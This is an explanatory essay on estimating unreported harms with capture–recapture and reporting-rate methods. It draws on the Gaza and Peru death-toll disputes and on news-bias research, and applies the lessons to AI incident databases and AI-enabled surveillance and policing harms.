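A database may hold few cases because harm is rare or because little of it is reported. Suppose police run 100,000 face recognition searches in a year, one search in 1,000 leads to a wrongful arrest, and the database records one in 20 of those arrests. It will hold five of the 100 wrongful arrests. It would also hold five cases if there had been only five wrongful arrests and reporters had found them all, or if there had been 5,000 and reporters had found one in 1,000.

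Demographers who study wars also have to account for unrecorded cases. In *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate death rates in Gaza by dividing reported deaths by the population at risk and by the reporting rate. Nobody knows the reporting rate exactly, so they use a range of plausible values and carry that uncertainty through to the result. For example, if a database holds ten cases from a country and the reporting rate could be anything from 1 to 50 percent, the true number is between 20 and 1,000.

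### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between several lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose two organisations each list people detained in the same city in the same year. The first list has n₁ names, the second has n₂, and m names are on both. If being on one list makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other, the first list should contain about the same share of the second list's names (m/n₂) as of all N detainees (n₁/N). Setting the two shares equal and solving for N gives:

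N = n₁n₂/m

In an invented example, two lists of detainees have 60 and 40 names, with 12 in common. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 40 names, or 30 percent, so its 60 names should be about 30 percent of all detainees. That gives an estimated total of 60 × 40 / 12 = 200 detainees. Together the lists name 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 people, so an estimated 112 are on neither list.

The result depends heavily on the overlap, as the table shows for the same two lists.

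| Names on both lists | People named | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94 | 400 | 306 |
| 12 | 88 | 200 | 112 |
| 24 | 76 | 100 | 24 |

If the organisations copy names from each other until they share 24, the estimate falls to 100, although the number of detainees hasn't changed. If they tend to record different people, perhaps because one works in the city centre and the other in the suburbs, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

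The lists can overlap too much even if the organisations never talk to each other, because some victims, such as well-known lawyers, are likely to be on both lists, while others, such as migrant labourers, are likely to be on neither. Researchers can reduce this problem by making separate estimates for different regions or kinds of victim, or by using more lists. With three lists, they can check whether two overlap more than expected among the people on the third. But they then have to assume something about how those two overlap among people who are not on the third.

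Adding more lists doesn't help count people who could never appear on any of them. Suppose another 300 people are in a secret prison and their families believe they have emigrated. The two lists still have 60 and 40 names with 12 in common, and the formula still gives 200, but the true number is 500. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, explain that every such estimate depends on how well a model built from observed cases fits the unobserved ones. Researchers can't check that fit from the lists alone.

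### Why AI incident databases make poor lists

The AIID and AIM are poorly suited to be the two lists because they share many of their sources, so a case in one is much more likely to be in the other as well. At best, the formula would estimate how many cases the press had covered. Like the people in the secret prison, a wrongful arrest that no newspaper reported would be left out. Adding AIAAIC as a third list would not solve this, because it relies on the press too.

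Matching the entries would also be difficult. AIM has at least four entries on the Minab school strike, while the AIID has one for years of surveillance in Xinjiang. If a researcher overlooked four of the 12 shared cases in the invented example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. Shared sources lower the estimate, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The databases' different definitions would also distort the result. If a researcher used only AIM's incidents, the near harms in the AIID would have no match there, which would inflate the estimate of unrecorded cases.

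### Deaths in Gaza

Deaths suit the method better because each person dies only once, and researchers can usually match records by name, age and perhaps identity number. In a 2025 *Lancet* study, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues applied capture–recapture to deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza between October 7, 2023 and June 30, 2024. They compared the health ministry's hospital morgue records, an online survey that the ministry distributed, and obituaries on social media.

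The researchers estimated 64,260 deaths in the Gaza war, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which describes the research as its own. The official count had missed about 41 percent of the estimated deaths. The headline of Arab News' *Gaza war death toll could be 40 percent higher, says study* is wrong, because the estimate was about 70 percent higher than the official count. A toll 40 percent higher would be about 53,000, which is below the confidence interval's lower bound.

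*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) criticises the study because two of its three lists came from the ministry, so the estimate was not fully independent of the official figures. It also points out that several plausible models fitted the same data, with intervals ranging from 47,457 to 88,332. The published interval therefore understates the uncertainty in the total.

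Spagat and colleagues' own study offers a better check because it used none of the three lists. Around the new year of 2025, Palestinian interviewers asked 2,000 households what had happened to each person who had lived with them on the day before the war. The researchers estimated from the answers that there had been 75,200 violent deaths by January 5, 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for that period, 49,090, was about 35 percent lower. The two studies cover different periods, so their totals should differ, but their estimates of the share of deaths that the ministry missed are broadly similar.

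The survey has its own gaps. Interviewers couldn't enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they questioned people displaced from those areas, who may have lost fewer or more relatives than those who stayed. Nobody could answer for households with no survivors. The survey also estimated that about 12,200 people were missing, and did not count them as dead.

The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin have challenged the survey in a letter to the journal that published it. According to Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*, they argue that interviewers covered only small parts of their assigned areas and may have missed differences within them. If so, the interval is probably too narrow, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Spagat and colleagues ran their analysis without the team that recorded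 the most deaths, but that would not correct a problem common to all the teams. Still, the error would have to be very large to bring the estimate down to the ministry's figure, which is more than 14,000 below the bottom of the interval.

### The dispute over Peru

Peru shows how much an estimate can depend on the statistician's choices, even when there are more lists and years to study them. From 1980 to 2000 the state fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group. In 2003 Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated that the conflict had killed 69,280 people, with an interval of 61,007 to 77,551. The commission's six sources together documented only 21,951 deaths. The commission attributed 46 percent of the killings to the Shining Path and 30 percent to the state.

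Human rights groups had mostly documented killings by the state. The Peruvian truth commission's own list held 9,034 of the 9,336 recorded killings by the Shining Path, so there was very little overlap between lists for these killings. *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), explains that the commission therefore estimated the deaths caused by both sides together and subtracted its estimate of those caused by the state. HRDAG is a non-profit whose researchers helped to produce the estimate.

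In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón published a reanalysis that rejected this indirect method. Rendón made direct estimates for the nine of 59 regions that had enough data and extrapolated to the other 50. The reanalysis estimated about 48,000 deaths, with the state responsible for more of them than the Shining Path. The dispute was therefore about who had killed more people as well as how many had died.

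Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who worked on the original estimate, replied that nine regions with unusually good data could not represent the rest. Their best argument came from a government survey, completed after the commission's report, that recorded many more killings by the Shining Path. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019) combines that survey with the 2003 data and uses a statistical model to fill in the perpetrator where a record didn't name one. This gives 19,636 known killings by the Shining Path, more than the 18,341 that Rendón had estimated for known and unknown killings together.

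The same figures give a real two-list estimate. The 2003 data contained 10,634 of these victims, the government survey contained 13,342, and 4,340 were in both. The formula gives 10,634 × 13,342 / 4,340, or about 32,691 killings, including 13,055 missing from both lists. Manrique-Vallier and Ball warn against relying on this number because the lists were not independent and some victims were much easier to find than others. They use it only to show that the true figure was probably far above 18,341.

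Their reply depends on matching the records correctly. If they had missed many duplicate records, their count of known victims would be too high. They calculated that Rendón's estimate before filling in missing perpetrators, 15,089, would be possible only if the lists shared at least 6,689 victims, 63 percent more than they had found. An overlap that large seems unlikely, so their objection to Rendón's figure is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that the commission's figure was right.

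Manrique-Vallier and colleagues revisited the question with seven lists and a newer model, and produced two estimates. They recommend the estimate of 58,234 deaths (interval 56,741 to 61,289). The other is 65,958 (interval 61,462 to 75,387). The two estimates use the same data and the same kind of model, and differ only in their starting assumptions about how likely the lists were to include a victim, yet their intervals don't overlap. Each interval measures only the uncertainty that remains after those assumptions are made, so a narrow interval can give false confidence.

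*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) applies another method to the commission's original data and gets 69,970. The similarity to the 2003 figure is reassuring about the calculation, but it isn't independent evidence because both figures use the same data. The conclusion that the Shining Path killed more people than the state still held in both of the seven-list estimates, with a probability of almost 100 percent in one and about 90 percent in the other.

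### Checking the news against another record

Researchers can measure a reporting rate more directly if they have a fuller record that doesn't depend on the press. The political scientist Nils Weidmann did this for Afghanistan in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016) by comparing news-based data on violence with the American military's incident reports. Violence was more likely to appear in the news-based data if it happened in an area with mobile phone coverage.

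Earlier research had found more recorded violence in places with phone coverage and concluded that phones helped armed groups to organise. Some of that pattern could arise because witnesses with phones can tell reporters what happened. The military's reports were also incomplete, since soldiers are more likely to record what happens near them, but they were useful because their gaps had different causes from the gaps in news reports.

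A leaked police file could serve the same purpose for AI-enabled harm. A researcher could check what share of the detentions on Xinjiang's Aksu List the press or a human rights group had recorded before the leak. That would give a reporting rate for one part of one prefecture over a short period. Applying the rate to Iran, or even to Xinjiang today, would be risky but better than guessing.

### What carries over to AI-enabled harms

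Capture–recapture could probably estimate how many people the police detained in a particular place, if researchers had two or more lists of names. A leaked police spreadsheet and a list compiled by relatives abroad would be more independent of each other than two news-based databases. But they would not be fully independent in Xinjiang, where having relatives abroad could itself lead to detention. People with relatives abroad would be more likely to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low.

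The harder problem is that most such lists record what happened to a person but not what part software played. Even a perfect death toll for Gaza would not show how many people died because Lavender had rated someone as a militant. To estimate that number, researchers would need to know how the army selected its targets in a representative sample of strikes, and the army holds the records of how it did so.

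The estimate also depends on what counts as a case. The Aksu List could add more than 2,000 cases or none, depending on whether the definition of AI requires a system to learn from data. Statistical intervals don't account for disagreement over definitions. Researchers could report a separate total for each definition, or estimate all detentions that followed an automated flag, whether or not the system counts as AI.

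### Other ways to estimate

Mengesha and colleagues propose a less ambitious approach for AI incidents in general. They sort methods into four tiers by the quality of the evidence and recommend using the best one available.

The first method is to measure harm directly. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Someone who looked only at the crash count would conclude that the cars had become more dangerous. A similar calculation for police face recognition would require a count of false matches that led to arrests, which a police force has little reason to publish.

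The second tier combines partial sources, or proxies. For example, surveys might show how many people use a product, and a company might have published how often that product fails. The incident databases provide a lower bound, once someone has removed the duplicates. In a closed country this bound is often close to zero. Knowing that at least one person was wrongfully arrested hardly helps anyone judge the scale of the problem.

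Mengesha and colleagues set out to use proxies to compare wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States in 2024 and 2025, but concluded that they could not tell whether the harm was growing faster than the use of the technology. They found six matching entries in the AIID for 2022, representing six people, and six for 2024, representing between 15 and 71 people. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented only two cases in each of those years. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 face recognition searches by April 2023, but nobody systematically counts searches by state and local police, who run most of them. There is little hope of making such a comparison for Iran, which lacks the open courts and free press of the United States.

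In the third tier, experts suggest a plausible range. They can draw on knowledge that isn't in any dataset, such as how often former detainees mention cameras. But experts on a closed country tend to read the same leaks and speak to the same exiles, so their agreement, like the overlap between two news-based databases, may be weaker evidence than it seems.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. That is better than publishing a number that readers will repeat without its caveats, but officials may treat the absence of an estimate as an absence of harm. Researchers can reduce that risk by naming the records they would need and who holds them. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues are more willing to publish estimates from poor data if the calculation includes the uncertainty. The two positions overlap, since even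 a range of 20 to 1,000 cases would pass the factor-of-100 test.

### When trends mislead

Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals. If a database records 5 percent of cases every year, it will undercount harms but still show whether they doubled. The reporting rate cancels out when a researcher divides one year's count by another's, but only if the rate stays the same. Repression can change it suddenly.

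In a hypothetical country, 200 people suffer AI-enabled harm in one year, and a database records 5 percent of the cases, or ten. The next year there is an uprising, the number of victims triples to 600, and the government shuts down the internet. The reporting rate falls to 1 percent, so the database records six cases. It shows a 40 percent fall in harm even though the number of victims has tripled. Iran's 2026 internet blackout created the conditions for this kind of error.

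When the network comes back and months of stored videos reach investigators at once, the rise in reports is likely to be mistaken for a rise in harms. Sorting cases by the date of the harm instead of the date of the report helps, but it can't recover videos that people deleted in the meantime. A leak or a more active editor can also create an apparent surge, as happened with the AIID's entries on Kosovo. Even an official series may not measure the same thing throughout. In Gaza, according to Arab News, the ministry's death count at first included only bodies that reached hospitals, and the ministry later added other methods.

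Deliberate harm makes trends even harder to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits harms from recorded use of a product, and that attackers don't disclose what they do. The method also compares totals for whole periods, so it can miss a wave of arrests that rises and falls within one year.

Researchers can sometimes check a trend in reports against evidence that doesn't depend on residents having internet access, such as the number of new graves in satellite images. Grave counts may show that deaths rose during a blackout while reports fell. Arrests can't be checked this way because they aren't visible in satellite images.
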